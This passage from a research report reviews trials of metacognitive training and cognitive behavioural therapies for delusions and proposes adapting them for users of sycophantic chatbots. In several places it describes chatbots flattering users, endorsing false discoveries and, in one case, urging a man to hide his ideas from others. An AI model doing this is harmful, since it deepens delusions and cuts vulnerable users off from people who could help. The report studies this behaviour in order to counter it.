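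The task may still measure something useful. Tripoli and colleagues cite a four-year follow-up in which patients who had jumped to conclusions later spent more days in hospital, even after adjustment for IQ. In their own study, people from the general population who reported more psychotic-like experiences asked for fewer beads, regardless of IQ. They are closer than patients to the delusion-prone people a preventive course would try to reach. But *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* found that delusion-prone people were no hastier than others, so the evidence is mixed.

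If the critics are right, a course that only slows people's decisions may help no more than general training in memory and attention. In any case, Moritz and Woodward's team has shifted its focus from hasty decisions to overconfidence, which is the bigger problem in long chatbot conversations.

### One-to-one and shorter versions

In group sessions, trainers mostly don't address individual delusions. MCT+, the one-to-one version, starts with similar exercises and then applies them to the patient's own beliefs. *Investigating the efficacy of an individualized metacognitive therapy program (MCT+) for psychosis* (Schneider, Brüne and colleagues, 2016) describes a course of up to 12 sessions in which the therapist picks the units that fit the patient's problems. Patient and therapist also work out how the illness developed and make a plan for recovery. The therapist still aims to raise doubt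 about the delusion without trying to talk the patient out of it.

MCT+ also suits people who can't take part in a group. The developers now recommend group training for mild to moderate delusions, and advise against it for people who are hostile, severely disorganised in their thinking, or too sure of a delusion to discuss anything. MCT-acute is a simplified version for acute wards.

So and colleagues cut the programme to four weekly one-to-one sessions for people with delusions, using only the modules on jumping to conclusions, changing beliefs and memory. After each session, patients wrote down a recent experience in which the bias had affected them and what they could do next time. The researchers also replaced examples unfamiliar in Hong Kong. Instead of the Prussian heir, patients heard about a woman who misread her colleagues' body language as a threat.

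An Italian version for young people replaces the word "psychosis" with softer terms such as "distress" and uses examples from school and friendships. Chatbot users without a diagnosis would probably need a similar adaptation, since they may not sign up for a psychosis course. A free app, COGITO, sends users short daily exercises. Lamarca and colleagues are testing a version in which an algorithm chooses each patient's homework while the group sessions stay the same.

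### Adapting the modules to chatbot conversations

Moritz and Woodward wrote the programme long before ChatGPT. The table below is this report's own proposal for adapting it, and no trial has tested it.

| Module | Situation with a chatbot | Rule to take home |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | You want to ask why your team went to lunch without you | Write down three possible causes first, and leave your suspicion out of the question |
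| Jumping to conclusions | The chatbot has agreed with your theory ten times | Count the ten replies as one source |
| Changing beliefs | An expert rejects your theory and the chatbot explains the rejection away | Decide beforehand what would change your mind, and stick to it |
| Empathy | The chatbot tells you what a colleague's curt email really means | Remember that it knows only what you typed about the colleague |
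| Memory | You remember the chatbot making the discovery | Scroll back to see who suggested it first |
| Mood | You feel that only the chatbot understands you | Look for an exception, such as a friend who once helped |
| Self-esteem | The chatbot calls you a genius | List things you value about yourself that don't depend on the theory |
| Stigma | You are ashamed of having believed the chatbot | Tell someone you trust, and show a clinician the conversation |

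The rule about ten replies matters most. Ten agreeing replies would justify 98% confidence if they were independent and each was as informative as a bead from a 60:40 jar. They would justify only 60% if they all repeated one such piece of evidence, and no change in confidence if the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was.

A chatbot's replies are rarely independent of one another, because each one builds on the conversation so far. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* contrasts chatbots with therapists, who keep an outside view. Chatbots also draw on their training and can sometimes search the web, but asking the same one again in the same conversation adds little independent evidence.

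Trainers could adapt the reversed cartoon by using a real chat log, with the owner's permission. Participants would first read the chatbot's announcement of a historic breakthrough and rate how likely it was to be true. They would then read earlier and earlier messages, rating the claim again after each one, until they reached the message in which the user first suggested the idea. This would show them that the chatbot's claim came from the user.

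The yellow card would need rewording, because someone who types "What is the evidence?" into a sycophantic chatbot may get a long list of reasons to believe the delusion. The card should tell users to look for evidence outside the chat.

The ten modules don't include practice with a partner who agrees with you and supplies reasons. In the existing exercises, the next picture is the same whatever people guess, and they often find out the right answer. Other members of the group can also disagree. A user alone with a chatbot has none of these safeguards and may never have the moment of surprise that the training relies on.

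A new module could recreate that situation. Participants would guess the title of a painting, discuss their guess with a chatbot secretly instructed to support it, and rate their confidence after every reply. The trainer would then reveal the real title and the chatbot's instructions. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle could also work. The topic should be trivial, because the exercise works by making people more confident in something false.

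## What the trials of metacognitive training found

Researchers have tested metacognitive training mainly on people with long-standing psychotic disorders. *Metacognition and Self-Disturbances in Schizophrenia* counts more than 40 clinical trials and at least ten meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one estimate. One of the broadest meta-analyses, *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis* (Penney, Sauvé and colleagues, 2022), covers 43 studies, 30 of them randomised, and pools results from 1,816 people.

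Trained patients ended up with milder delusions than comparison patients, with an effect size of 0.69. The effect was 0.50 for positive symptoms overall (delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking) and 0.26 for hallucinations alone. Everyday functioning and self-esteem also improved, with effect sizes of 0.41 and 0.17, but the effect was only 0.16 for the thinking biases that the modules teach about. If conviction ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and changed as much as delusion scores did, trained patients would end up about 17 points less sure of their delusions than comparison patients.

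The gains seem to last. Up to a year later, trained patients were still ahead by 0.39 on a combined measure of symptoms and biases. Too few randomised trials followed patients beyond a year to allow a pooled estimate.

The average participant was 37 years old and had been ill for 13 years, unlike a heavy chatbot user whose delusion is a few weeks old. Penney and colleagues also included studies without random assignment, and a few had no comparison group at all, so their gains include any recovery that would have happened without the training. In the randomised trials alone, the effects were still in the same direction, but the effect on biases was no longer clearly different from zero.

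### The dispute over which studies to count

Six years earlier, a Dutch team had reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Metacognitive training for schizophrenia spectrum patients* (2016), van Oosterhout, Smit and colleagues pooled nine studies of positive symptoms and seven of delusions. The effects were 0.26 and 0.22, and neither was statistically significant. The effect on delusions fell to 0.03 after correction for publication bias, the tendency of studies with disappointing results to stay unpublished. It was −0.02 in studies that analysed everyone assigned to a group, including people who dropped out.

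In a reply titled "Jumping to negative conclusions", Moritz and several co-authors accused the Dutch team of applying its criteria inconsistently and leaving out eligible studies. The Dutch team responded with its own letter, in which it asked whether meta-analyses should favour quality or quantity. According to Moritz and colleagues, the Dutch researchers acknowledged in that letter that the effects became significant once they added newer studies, with effect sizes of 0.32 for positive symptoms and 0.31 for delusions.

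The two sides disagree less than their letters suggest. The original estimate for positive symptoms only just missed statistical significance, and raising the estimate for delusions from 0.22 to 0.31 changes the conclusion more than it changes the likely benefit to a patient. The Dutch team's stronger point was that adding more trials doesn't help much if they share the same weaknesses.

Meinhart, Sauvé and colleagues (2025) later compared the competing meta-analyses in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT): a systematic meta-review of its effectiveness*. They recalculated five estimates of the effect on delusions, from meta-analyses by Jiang, van Oosterhout, Eichner and Berna, Liu, and Penney.

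| Meta-analysis | Studies of delusions | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, 2015 | 4 | 0.13 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2016 | 7 | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.50 |
| Eichner and Berna, 2016 | 11 | 0.41 | 0.07 to 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2018 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.13 to 0.64 |
| Penney and colleagues, 2022 | 23 | 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.89 |

The meta-analyses with more studies generally found larger effects. Penney and colleagues attribute their higher estimates mainly to newer, high-quality trials. The five meta-analyses share many of the same trials, so their results are not independent confirmations. The main figure in Meinhart and colleagues' summary, an effect of 0.64 on delusions, is a recalculation of Penney and colleagues' result.

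Meinhart and colleagues graded all the significant evidence as "weak", the lowest of their four grades for significant results. The grade sounds worse than it is, because their rules require more than 1,000 treated patients for anything higher, and research on psychosis rarely reaches that number. It is more worrying that they rated none of the meta-analyses above "low" for methodological quality, and that the largest trial in each of the five meta-analyses of delusions found no significant effect.

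Results also varied widely between studies. Meinhart and colleagues used the spread in Penney and colleagues' data to estimate that the true effect on delusions in a new, similar study could lie anywhere between −0.50 and 1.78. The training may work well in some settings and do nothing in others, and researchers can't yet tell where it will work. Penney and colleagues tested whether age, sex, length of illness, group or individual format, or type of comparison group influenced the results, but found nothing they could interpret for delusions.

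Publication bias is harder to judge. If small studies with poor results go unpublished, the remaining small studies show larger benefits, on average, than the large ones. Penney and colleagues found this pattern for cognitive biases, hallucinations, negative symptoms (such as lack of motivation), self-esteem and quality of life, but not for delusions. They consider publication bias likely only for cognitive biases, because no trial was designed mainly to test the other affected outcomes. If they are right, even the small effect of 0.16 on cognitive biases is probably too high.

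Moritz co-authored both favourable reviews. For the review by Penney and colleagues, he checked that the search was complete but did not select or analyse studies. For the review by Meinhart and colleagues, he helped settle disagreements about which papers to include. Meinhart's team also excluded a critical meta-analysis of group therapy by Burlingame and colleagues for misclassifying treatments, citing a critique by Moritz. They used Burlingame's revised version instead, which found an effect of 0.19 on positive symptoms.

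Several of Meinhart's co-authors had written meta-analyses that the team was grading, though they gave their own work low ratings, which suggests they were honest. The Dutch reviewers had a stake too, since the largest trial in their analysis was their own and had found no benefit. An effect on delusions of 0.3 to 0.4 is a safer working assumption than 0.69. It fits both the Dutch team's updated figure and the estimate from Liu's group in Taiwan. On the earlier scale, it would be a difference in conviction of about 8 to 10 points.

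### Four trials

The programme failed in a carefully run Dutch trial. In *Metacognitive group training for schizophrenia spectrum patients with delusions*, van Oosterhout, Krabbendam and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 patients to usual care with or without group training, and measured delusions at the start, after 8 weeks and after 24 weeks. Delusions eased in both groups, and the training made no difference to them. It also didn't change paranoid thinking, cognitive insight or patients' own reports of their thinking biases, and it was not cost-effective. Only 111 patients completed the trial.

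New treatments normally look better when compared with usual care, because only the treated group gets extra attention and a reason to hope, so a null result is hard to explain away. Moritz had approved the protocol beforehand, and he and his colleagues call the trial carefully designed. They suggest that it failed because many of the patients were acutely ill, which may have made it hard for them to follow the sessions or work as a group. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. The result also led them to advise against group training for severe delusions and to shift their focus to overconfidence.

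Moritz's own large trial had a better result against a tougher comparison. His team assigned 76 patients to group metacognitive training and 74 to cognitive remediation, which exercises abilities such as memory and attention. The assessors did not know which treatment each patient had received. After three years, the metacognitive training group still had milder positive symptoms than the remediation group. Penney and colleagues report that the metacognitive training group also had better self-esteem and quality of life by then, although the two groups had not differed on either measure after four weeks or six months.

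This delayed benefit could be real, since someone who has become less quick to see hostility in other people might need a few years to rebuild friendships and confidence. But a difference that appears only at the last measurement can also arise by chance, or because different kinds of patients drop out of the two groups. No other trial has run long enough to check. A later analysis of the same trial suggested that patients with low self-esteem, poor quality of life and social anxiety or withdrawal might benefit most. If that is also true outside the clinic, the training might be especially useful to isolated chatbot users.

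*Metacognitive training in patients recovering from a first psychosis* (Pos, Meijer and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Amsterdam with the patients most similar to the first-episode cases at Vanderbilt. The researchers excluded people with the most severe symptoms and recruited 50 young adults who had recently developed psychosis. Half had eight weekly sessions of metacognitive training with an experienced psychiatric nurse. The other half had eight sessions of occupational therapy, in which they worked on practical tasks and on their goals for work or study. Assessors did not know which group each patient was in.

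Besides filling in the usual questionnaires, patients carried a small computer that beeped at random ten times a day, for six days before treatment and six days after. At each beep they rated their mood and their suspicions on scales from 1 to 7. Whenever they reported a delusional experience, such as a feeling that others were watching them, they also rated how sure they were of it. This method records beliefs as they occur, so it doesn't depend on patients remembering how convinced they felt last week.

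The training had no detectable advantage. Average conviction fell from 5.3 to 4.9 in the trained group and stayed at 4.9 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paranoia fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The share of patients who decided after one or two beads fell from 52% to 40% with the training and from 48% to 47% without it, but this difference was not significant either. A trial this small could miss a modest benefit, and the effect on one part of cognitive insight was 0.44, though it was not significant.

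Pos and colleagues did find one difference between the groups. The link between bad moods and paranoid thoughts weakened after the training but grew stronger in the occupational therapy group. They suggest that patients had learned to notice when a low mood was making them more suspicious, which would be useful to someone who turns to a chatbot when anxious. The finding is tentative because the occupational therapy group had reported worse mood and more paranoia at the start and lost more participants. Pos and colleagues also point to a larger Spanish trial in early psychosis, which compared the training with psychoeducation and found improvements in several biases.

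In an Australian trial, Ryan Balzan and colleagues randomly assigned 54 people with delusions to either MCT+, the one-to-one version of the training, or cognitive remediation, with 27 in each group. Psychiatric News (2018) reported that delusions eased significantly more with MCT+, and that the improvement was still there at six months. All but two of the patients were also taking antipsychotic medication, so the trial shows what the therapy adds to drugs but provides little evidence about people like the Danish man who never took them.

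The results of these four trials correlate more closely with who ran them than with the comparison treatment. Both favourable trials come from the programme's developers or their close collaborator Balzan, who co-wrote their history of the programme. Lydia Krabbendam co-authored both unfavourable ones. Four trials chosen for their differences can't establish this pattern, and there are exceptions. *Efficacy of metacognitive training on symptom severity, neurocognition and social cognition*, a trial of 46 patients led from Hungary, found that symptoms improved more with training than with usual care and kept improving over the next six months. Even so, a large trial run by people with no stake in the programme would be more useful than another meta-analysis.

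### Why delusions improve more than biases

The theory behind the training is that biases help to cause delusions, so weakening the biases should weaken the delusions. Penney and colleagues found a smaller benefit for the biases (0.16) than for the delusions (0.69), the reverse of what the theory suggests. Other reviews have reported similar results. *Baseline cognitive insight moderates the efficacy of metacognitive training for psychosis* (Goncalves, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) cites a grading exercise that gave the programme its strongest recommendation for delusions but only grade 4 for metacognition. It also cites a 2026 meta-analysis in which cognitive behavioural therapies designed to change biases had limited and inconsistent effects on them.

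If the training affects delusions only through the biases, and the relationship is linear, then a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in biases should reduce delusions by at most 0.16, and by that much only if the two are perfectly correlated. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3, the expected fall is 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.05. The measured fall in delusions is larger than this rough estimate, so either the trials greatly underestimated the change in biases or most of the benefit comes from something else.

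Poor measurement could explain part of the gap between 0.69 and 0.16. Random error in a test shrinks the observed effect, which equals the true effect multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error), and it would have to be about 0.05 to shrink a true effect of 0.69 to 0.16. No usable test is that unreliable, so random error can't explain the whole gap.

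However, the tests may measure the wrong thing. The beads task measures haste, while the developers mainly target overconfidence. A patient could learn to hold beliefs less firmly without asking for more beads. About half of the patients in the Amsterdam trial didn't jump to conclusions to begin with, so training could not reduce their haste. Lemmers-Jansen and Moritz describe the effects on jumping to conclusions as mixed.

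Penney and colleagues argue that because the sessions don't treat symptoms directly, the fall in symptoms suggests that the biases weakened. But the fall could have other causes. In the group sessions, patients also meet people with similar experiences, play games together and spend time with a trainer who takes them seriously. They may also expect to get better. More than half of the results on delusions in Penney and colleagues' analysis came from comparisons with usual care, which provides none of this.

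Blinding the assessors only partly solves the problem, because ratings of delusions depend on what patients say, and patients know which treatment they had. Someone who has spent eight weeks hearing that certainty is a warning sign may report less of it out of politeness. The trial of personalised homework by Lamarca and colleagues is double-blind only because everyone in it attends the same group sessions, so it can't show whether the training itself works.

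*Efficacy of metacognitive interventions for psychiatric disorders* (2024), a meta-analysis covering several disorders, provides the best evidence on how much patients' expectations contribute to the benefit. It found effect sizes in favour of metacognitive training of 0.45 against usual care, 0.46 against other psychological treatments and 0.15 against placebo conditions, which offer patients attention without an active treatment. The small advantage over placebo suggests that attention and hope account for much of the benefit, but the larger advantage over other treatments suggests the opposite, since those provide attention and hope too. The meta-analysis can't resolve this conflict because each figure comes from different trials, many of which didn't report what patients expected.

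Alternatively, the training may work through a change that the standard tests miss. Moritz and colleagues think it works mainly by lowering people's confidence and making them more willing to consider alternatives, and they suggest that antipsychotic drugs may act partly in the same way. The weaker link between mood and paranoia in Amsterdam suggests an emotional route instead. Nobody has shown that either change happens before delusions ease, which a test of the mechanism would need to show.

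If metacognitive training works by lowering people's confidence in their judgments, an app could teach this to a chatbot user alone at home. But if most of the benefit comes from the company of the group, an app would lose that benefit, and a weekly meeting about almost anything might help an isolated user as much as the training does.

### Who gains most in cognitive insight

Cognitive insight, a person's readiness to question their own beliefs, is probably the standard outcome closest to what a heavy chatbot user would need. Researchers usually measure it with the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, a 15-item questionnaire with two subscales. Self-reflectiveness (0 to 27) is the willingness to admit that one may be wrong, and self-certainty (0 to 18) is confidence in one's own judgement and resistance to correction. The composite score is self-reflectiveness minus self-certainty, and a higher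 score means better insight.

Earlier results were inconsistent. Goncalves and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of six randomised trials that found an improvement of 0.46 in self-reflectiveness, 0.23 in self-certainty and 1.11 in the composite. Given the spread of scores in Goncalves and colleagues' own data, the first two improvements should produce a composite improvement of about 0.5, not 1.11. The figures may come from different trials, or one or two trials may have had extreme results. *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*, which appears to summarise the same meta-analysis, adds that the gain in self-reflectiveness persisted at follow-up but self-certainty improved only immediately after treatment, which is discouraging for a programme aimed at overconfidence.

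Goncalves and colleagues suspected that the trials had mixed people who needed the training with people who didn't. They gathered the individual records of 614 patients from 13 studies, 355 of whom had received some form of metacognitive training. This let them test whether the benefit depended on each patient's condition at the start, which published averages can't show.

Among patients who began with low composite insight scores (3 or below), metacognitive training improved insight by 0.58 compared with the control conditions. For those with moderate or high scores, the effect was about 0.16 and not significant. Similarly, self-certainty improved by 0.52 in the most certain third of patients and hardly at all in the least certain third. At the outset, 26.5% of patients already had high insight (a composite score of 10 or more).

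Goncalves and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, meaning that people who already scored well had little room to improve. This can't be literally true, because the composite goes up to 27. More likely, people who already question their beliefs a fair amount have no reason to question them much more, and might be worse off if they did.

Low scorers may have improved more partly because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average even without treatment. A randomised control group normally allows for this, but the researchers pooled control patients across studies, and the two groups differed in age by about three years. The pattern held when they adjusted for age and for differences between studies. Another limitation is that patients with poor insight had to judge their own insight on the questionnaire. The greater benefit for low scorers accounted for only about 1% of the variation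 in patients' outcomes, and the researchers, who again include Moritz, say that the practical importance of such modest changes is unknown.

The findings suggest that a general course would do little for healthy chatbot users, because many of them may already question their beliefs about as much as the patients who gained nothing. If one heavy user in ten started with low insight and improved by 0.58, and the rest didn't change, the average improvement would be 0.06. A trial would need about 4,700 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that effect, compared with about 50 if it enrolled only people with low insight.

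This is an inference from patients, since all 614 participants had a diagnosis and nobody has shown that healthy people with low scores respond as patients do. A single score may also mislead when chatbots are involved, because a user could have good insight at sign-up and lose it after two months of flattery. A screening test at sign-up would then miss someone the course is meant for. Brief, repeated checks of how certain users are about the ideas they discuss with the chatbot might work better.

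The evidence conflicts on how the severity of symptoms affects the benefit of training. Lemmers-Jansen and Moritz report the largest effects in patients with mild to moderate symptoms who complete two full cycles of the programme. Goncalves and colleagues mention a parallel analysis, still under review, in which the effect on positive symptoms was larger when those symptoms were more severe at the start. Both findings could be true if the training helps most in the middle of the range, where patients have symptoms that can improve but can still take part in a discussion. Delusion-prone users without a diagnosis would fall below this middle range.

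### Signs of harm

Few researchers have looked for harm from metacognitive training. Pos and colleagues reported no adverse events among their 50 patients. Penney and colleagues pooled results on symptoms, biases, self-esteem, quality of life and functioning, but not side effects. Average scores can also improve while a minority of patients get worse.

The clearest warning comes from a German study of 176 patients that Penney and colleagues describe, in which positive symptoms and biases both got worse after the modules on mood and self-esteem. The researchers tracked symptoms and biases after individual modules and over the whole course. Biases fell most after the module on changing beliefs, and positive symptoms improved slightly after the second module on empathy.

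Thinking about failures and low self-worth may have upset some patients, and distress can worsen paranoia. But the study had no control group, so the rises may reflect ordinary fluctuations in the illness. The study also covered ten modules and more than one outcome, so a few changes for the worse are likely by chance. Self-esteem rose slightly on average across the five studies that Penney and colleagues pooled for that outcome, which is evidence against lasting damage.

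The risk could be greater for someone whose chatbot has spent weeks calling them a genius. Delusions can support self-esteem, so a user who starts to doubt their supposed discovery may lose that support within days, and perhaps also the chatbot they thought of as a friend. The self-esteem module would then matter more to them than to most patients, but they would take it when they were easiest to hurt. Anyone adapting the course should measure mood and suspicion after every session and have a clinician ready to step in if either gets worse.

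## What trials of reality testing and slower reasoning found

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis addresses the delusion directly, which metacognitive training mostly does not. The therapist and patient discuss what led to the belief, how it affects the patient's life and what else could explain the same events. They may also use reality testing, which means gathering evidence to check a belief, often through a behavioural experiment that tests what the belief predicts.

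### How a behavioural experiment works

Suppose, as an invented example, that a man has spent six weeks working with a chatbot on a formula that he thinks can tell whether any number is prime. The chatbot has called it a historic discovery, and he is 90% sure that it works. A therapist might take him through four steps:

1. **Agree on what the belief predicts.** If the formula works, it should also work on numbers that he and the chatbot have never tried. He writes down that it will get at least 18 out of 20 right.
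2. **Name an alternative.** He and the chatbot may have adjusted the formula until it fitted their own examples. In that case it should do about as well as guessing, or 10 out of 20.
3. **Run the experiment.** A friend uses ordinary mathematical software to pick ten primes and ten similar-looking numbers that are not prime, and keeps the answers. The man applies the formula on paper and gets 11 right.
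4. **Re-rate conviction.** He is now 45% sure, and thinks the formula may need a small correction. He corrects it, predicts 18 out of 20 again and tries 20 new numbers. This time he gets 9 right, and his conviction falls to 15%.

An ideal reasoner would have changed his mind faster. If the formula were right 90% of the time, the chance of getting exactly 11 out of 20 would be about 1 in 19,000. With guessing, the chance is about 1 in 6, roughly 3,000 times as high. That should cut his conviction from 90% to about 0.3% after the first test. Real people rarely change their minds that much at once, especially if the belief has become important to them, so therapists usually repeat the experiment. The written prediction makes it harder to decide afterwards that 11 was a good score.

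People with delusions often avoid situations that could prove them wrong. Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Mechanisms of Change in Virtual Reality-based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, describe someone who expects hostile looks and therefore avoids eye contact. This brings some relief, but the person never finds out that most of the looks aren't hostile. Psychologists call such habits safety behaviours. Secrecy can also keep a supposed discovery from being tested. ChatGPT urged the Danish man to hide his ideas from people who would not understand, which cut him off from anyone who might have talked him out of them.

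CBT for psychosis has a modest effect on average. *A 6-month supported online program for the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Isham and colleagues, 2025) reports that older forms of it had an effect size of 0.3 on positive symptoms compared with usual care, close to the cautious estimate for metacognitive training. *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia* (Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of meta-analyses that found small to medium effects on delusions and other psychotic symptoms at the end of treatment, but these had gone after 6 to 12 months. Another review it cites found that therapies focused on paranoia alone came closer to a medium effect.

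*Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions*, a review by Thomas Ward and Philippa Garety, points to a possible reason. Neither standard CBT nor medication changes patients' tendency to jump to conclusions or their belief flexibility, yet patients who start with some belief flexibility improve more. Garety's group in London therefore tried to train patients directly to hold beliefs more flexibly and jump to conclusions less.

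### From a single computer session to SlowMo

The group's first version used only neutral puzzles. It made patients gather more information before deciding, but few became less sure of their delusions. The next version, the Maudsley Review Training Programme, added material closer to patients' fears. In one task, patients watch a clip in which someone in a café seems to stare and point at them. They list possible explanations and can then ask for more clips. The last clip shows a television behind them with sport on it.

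In *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions* (2011), Waller, Freeman and colleagues tried this programme on 13 people who had held their main delusion for an average of nearly 14 years. After one session of about an hour and a half, average conviction fell from 98% to 83%. Patients' ratings of the possibility that they were mistaken rose from 11% to 27%. About eight of the 13 became less sure, some much less.

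The study had no control group, and the researcher who ran the sessions also did the assessments, so some patients may have given the answers they thought she wanted. But one follow-up comment describes a change in behaviour. A patient saw a woman walking round the estate, which would normally have seemed suspicious, and asked a neighbour about her. The woman was looking for her lost cat. Another patient was still just as certain of being under surveillance, because there could be "no other reason" for a security van to be there.

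A larger experiment was less encouraging, finding no significant change in conviction. Garety, Waller and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Change in Delusions*, randomly assigned 101 patients to the Maudsley programme or to unrelated computer tasks of similar length. The groups did not differ in paranoia immediately afterwards. After two weeks of homework, in which patients applied the lessons to everyday situations, paranoia was lower in the trained group, with an effect size of 0.36. The assessors knew who had received the training.

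In *Thinking Well*, Waller, Emsley and colleagues (2015) added four weekly sessions with a psychologist. Each patient chose a goal that the delusion made difficult. One, who believed a government agency was targeting them, wanted to get to the local shops more often. Patients also filled in thought records, writing down an upsetting thought and considering whether they had reached it too quickly. The researchers randomly assigned 31 people, about two thirds of them to the therapy. Of the 31, 28 started the study.

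In the therapy group, average conviction was 79% at the start, 74% after the computer programme and 55% after the sessions. Two weeks later it had risen to 66%. Over those two weeks, the effect on conviction compared with usual care fell from 0.60 to 0.38, and the effect on distress fell from 1.30 to 0.49. With so few patients, all these figures are very uncertain, and the assessors again knew who had been treated. But a benefit that shrinks this quickly would be a problem for someone who goes home to a chatbot that still writes as if the discovery were real.

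SlowMo, the final version, has eight one-to-one sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Patients see their worries on a touchscreen as thought bubbles, learn to notice "fast thinking" and practise slowing down to find safer thoughts. A phone app gives them the same thoughts and tips between sessions. Garety, Ward and colleagues tested SlowMo on 361 people with long-standing, distressing paranoia (*Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia*, 2021). Half received SlowMo with usual care and half received usual care alone. This time the assessors did not know who was in which group.

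SlowMo narrowly missed statistical significance on its main outcome, self-rated paranoia at 24 weeks. On a scale from 32 to 160, the SlowMo group reported 5.3 points less paranoia than the comparison group (effect size 0.20, p = 0.06). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. At 12 weeks, just after treatment, the difference was a significant 8.1 points (effect size 0.30).

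SlowMo did better on other measures. When assessors rated the delusions, the effect on conviction was 0.31 at 12 weeks and 0.43 at 24 weeks, and the effect on distress was 0.50 and then 0.43. Well-being and quality of life also improved. The trial measured so many outcomes that some were likely to favour SlowMo by chance, but the overall pattern suggests a small real benefit. Some of that benefit may come from time with a therapist, which the usual-care group didn't get.

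Patients' average rating of the possibility that they were mistaken rose from 35% to 45% with SlowMo, compared with a rise from 35% to 38% under usual care. SlowMo patients also worried less. But they were no better at coming up with other explanations for their experiences, and they jumped to conclusions about as often as the comparison group. *SlowMo therapy, a new digital blended therapy for fear of harm* examined what 140 patients had entered in the programme and found that 85% had entered general coping thoughts, while 76% had entered specific alternatives to a worry. SlowMo may therefore work partly by calming people down.

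It's hard to tell how much the phone app contributed. Of the patients whose use could be assessed, 71% met the trial's standard for using it, but the standard required only one interaction with the home screen after at least three sessions.

### Feeling Safe and the comparison with befriending

Daniel Freeman's group in Oxford views persecutory delusions as mistaken beliefs about danger, which people can give up once they learn they are safe. In the Feeling Safe Programme, patients first choose from modules on problems that keep the fear going, such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence. They then test whether they are safe by going into situations they fear without using their usual safety behaviours. On average, patients spent about six and a half of their 19 sessions outside doing these tests.

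*Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) tested the programme against befriending, a much tougher comparison than usual care. The same nine psychologists delivered both treatments over six months. In the befriending sessions they were empathetic, avoided confrontation and talked mainly about everyday topics. All 130 patients had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months with at least 60% conviction.

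Average conviction fell from 87% to 49% with Feeling Safe and from 86% to 60% with befriending, an adjusted difference of 10.7 points. Conviction fell below 50%, the trial's definition of recovery, in 51% of the Feeling Safe group and 35% of the befriending group, but this difference was not statistically significant. At 12 months, conviction was still lower in the Feeling Safe group, but the difference was no longer significant. Overall severity of delusions was significantly lower with Feeling Safe at both points.

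The paper reports effect sizes of 0.86 for conviction and 1.20 for severity, and calls these the largest effects seen for persistent delusions. Freeman and colleagues divided the difference by the spread of scores at the start, which was small because the trial excluded people with low conviction. By six months, conviction ratings ranged much more widely. Dividing the same 10.7-point difference by the six-month spread gives an effect size of about 0.34 for conviction, and the same method gives about 0.55 for severity. These are still good results against an active treatment. In two earlier trials, CBT for psychosis had done no better than befriending by the end of treatment.

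Conviction fell by 27 points after befriending alone. Some of that fall would probably have happened without treatment, but regular company may also have helped, as it may in metacognitive training groups. A sycophantic chatbot is superficially similar to befriending because it is friendly and rarely disagrees. But the psychologists who provided the befriending steered conversation towards ordinary life, whereas a chatbot will discuss a delusion for as long as the user likes.

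It is less clear that the outdoor tests caused Feeling Safe's advantage, because patients' use of safety behaviours fell by similar amounts in both groups. The Danish FaceYourFears trial also raises doubts. Jeppesen and colleagues randomly assigned 254 people with paranoia to ten sessions of either standard CBT or CBT in which they faced feared situations through a virtual reality headset. Among those who completed the treatment, the headset group spent 98 minutes facing such situations during sessions and the standard group spent 9. Yet paranoia fell by almost the same amount in both groups (effect size 0.04).

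A smaller trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, *Virtual-reality cognitive behavior therapy versus cognitive behavior therapy for paranoid ideation*, had patients rate their paranoia as they went about daily life. The virtual-reality group reported less paranoia than the comparison group after treatment but not three months later, and only 56 of the 98 participants gave usable ratings after treatment. Facing more feared situations doesn't seem to be enough alone. The conclusions patients draw from them may matter more, but neither trial tested that.

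### Support through a phone

Most of these therapies take many hours with a trained psychologist, which a heavy chatbot user without a diagnosis is unlikely to get. Recent projects have therefore moved some of the therapy onto phones. Feeling Safer, an online version of Feeling Safe, offers up to ten modules in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, with a short weekly call from a mental health worker. Freeman and colleagues tested it with 14 patients and found that delusions fell by 3.0 standard deviations.

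That number can't be compared with the others in this section because the study had no control group. In the original trial, the Feeling Safe group improved by 2.8 standard deviations from start to finish, but was only 1.2 ahead of the befriending group. The psychologists who supported the 14 patients also all co-wrote the study's paper. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* sets out the plan for a controlled trial with 484 patients. It will compare support from CBT therapists, graduate psychologists and peer workers (people who have had mental health problems themselves) with usual care.

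Other apps try to help while a delusion is troubling someone. In *Feasibility, acceptability and preliminary clinical outcomes of a brief coping-focused intervention*, Böge, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) combined an app with four therapy sessions in Berlin. For six days, the app asked patients about their delusions and circumstances ten times a day. The researchers used the answers to work out what made each person's delusions stronger or weaker. Patient and therapist then chose three coping strategies, and the app sent five reminders a day. Ten of the 13 patients finished, and their delusions eased, but again there was no control group.

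Patients can use an app called STOP without a therapist. They read about ambiguous situations, such as a stranger staring at them, and complete word tasks that lead to a harmless explanation, such as curiosity. *Transdiagnostic App–Based Cognitive Bias Modification Intervention for Paranoia* reports preliminary evidence that such exercises can change how people interpret events, based on a test of an earlier desktop version with 63 people. A randomised trial of the app compares it with an app in which patients only read text. The researchers do not appear to have published STOP's effect on paranoia yet.

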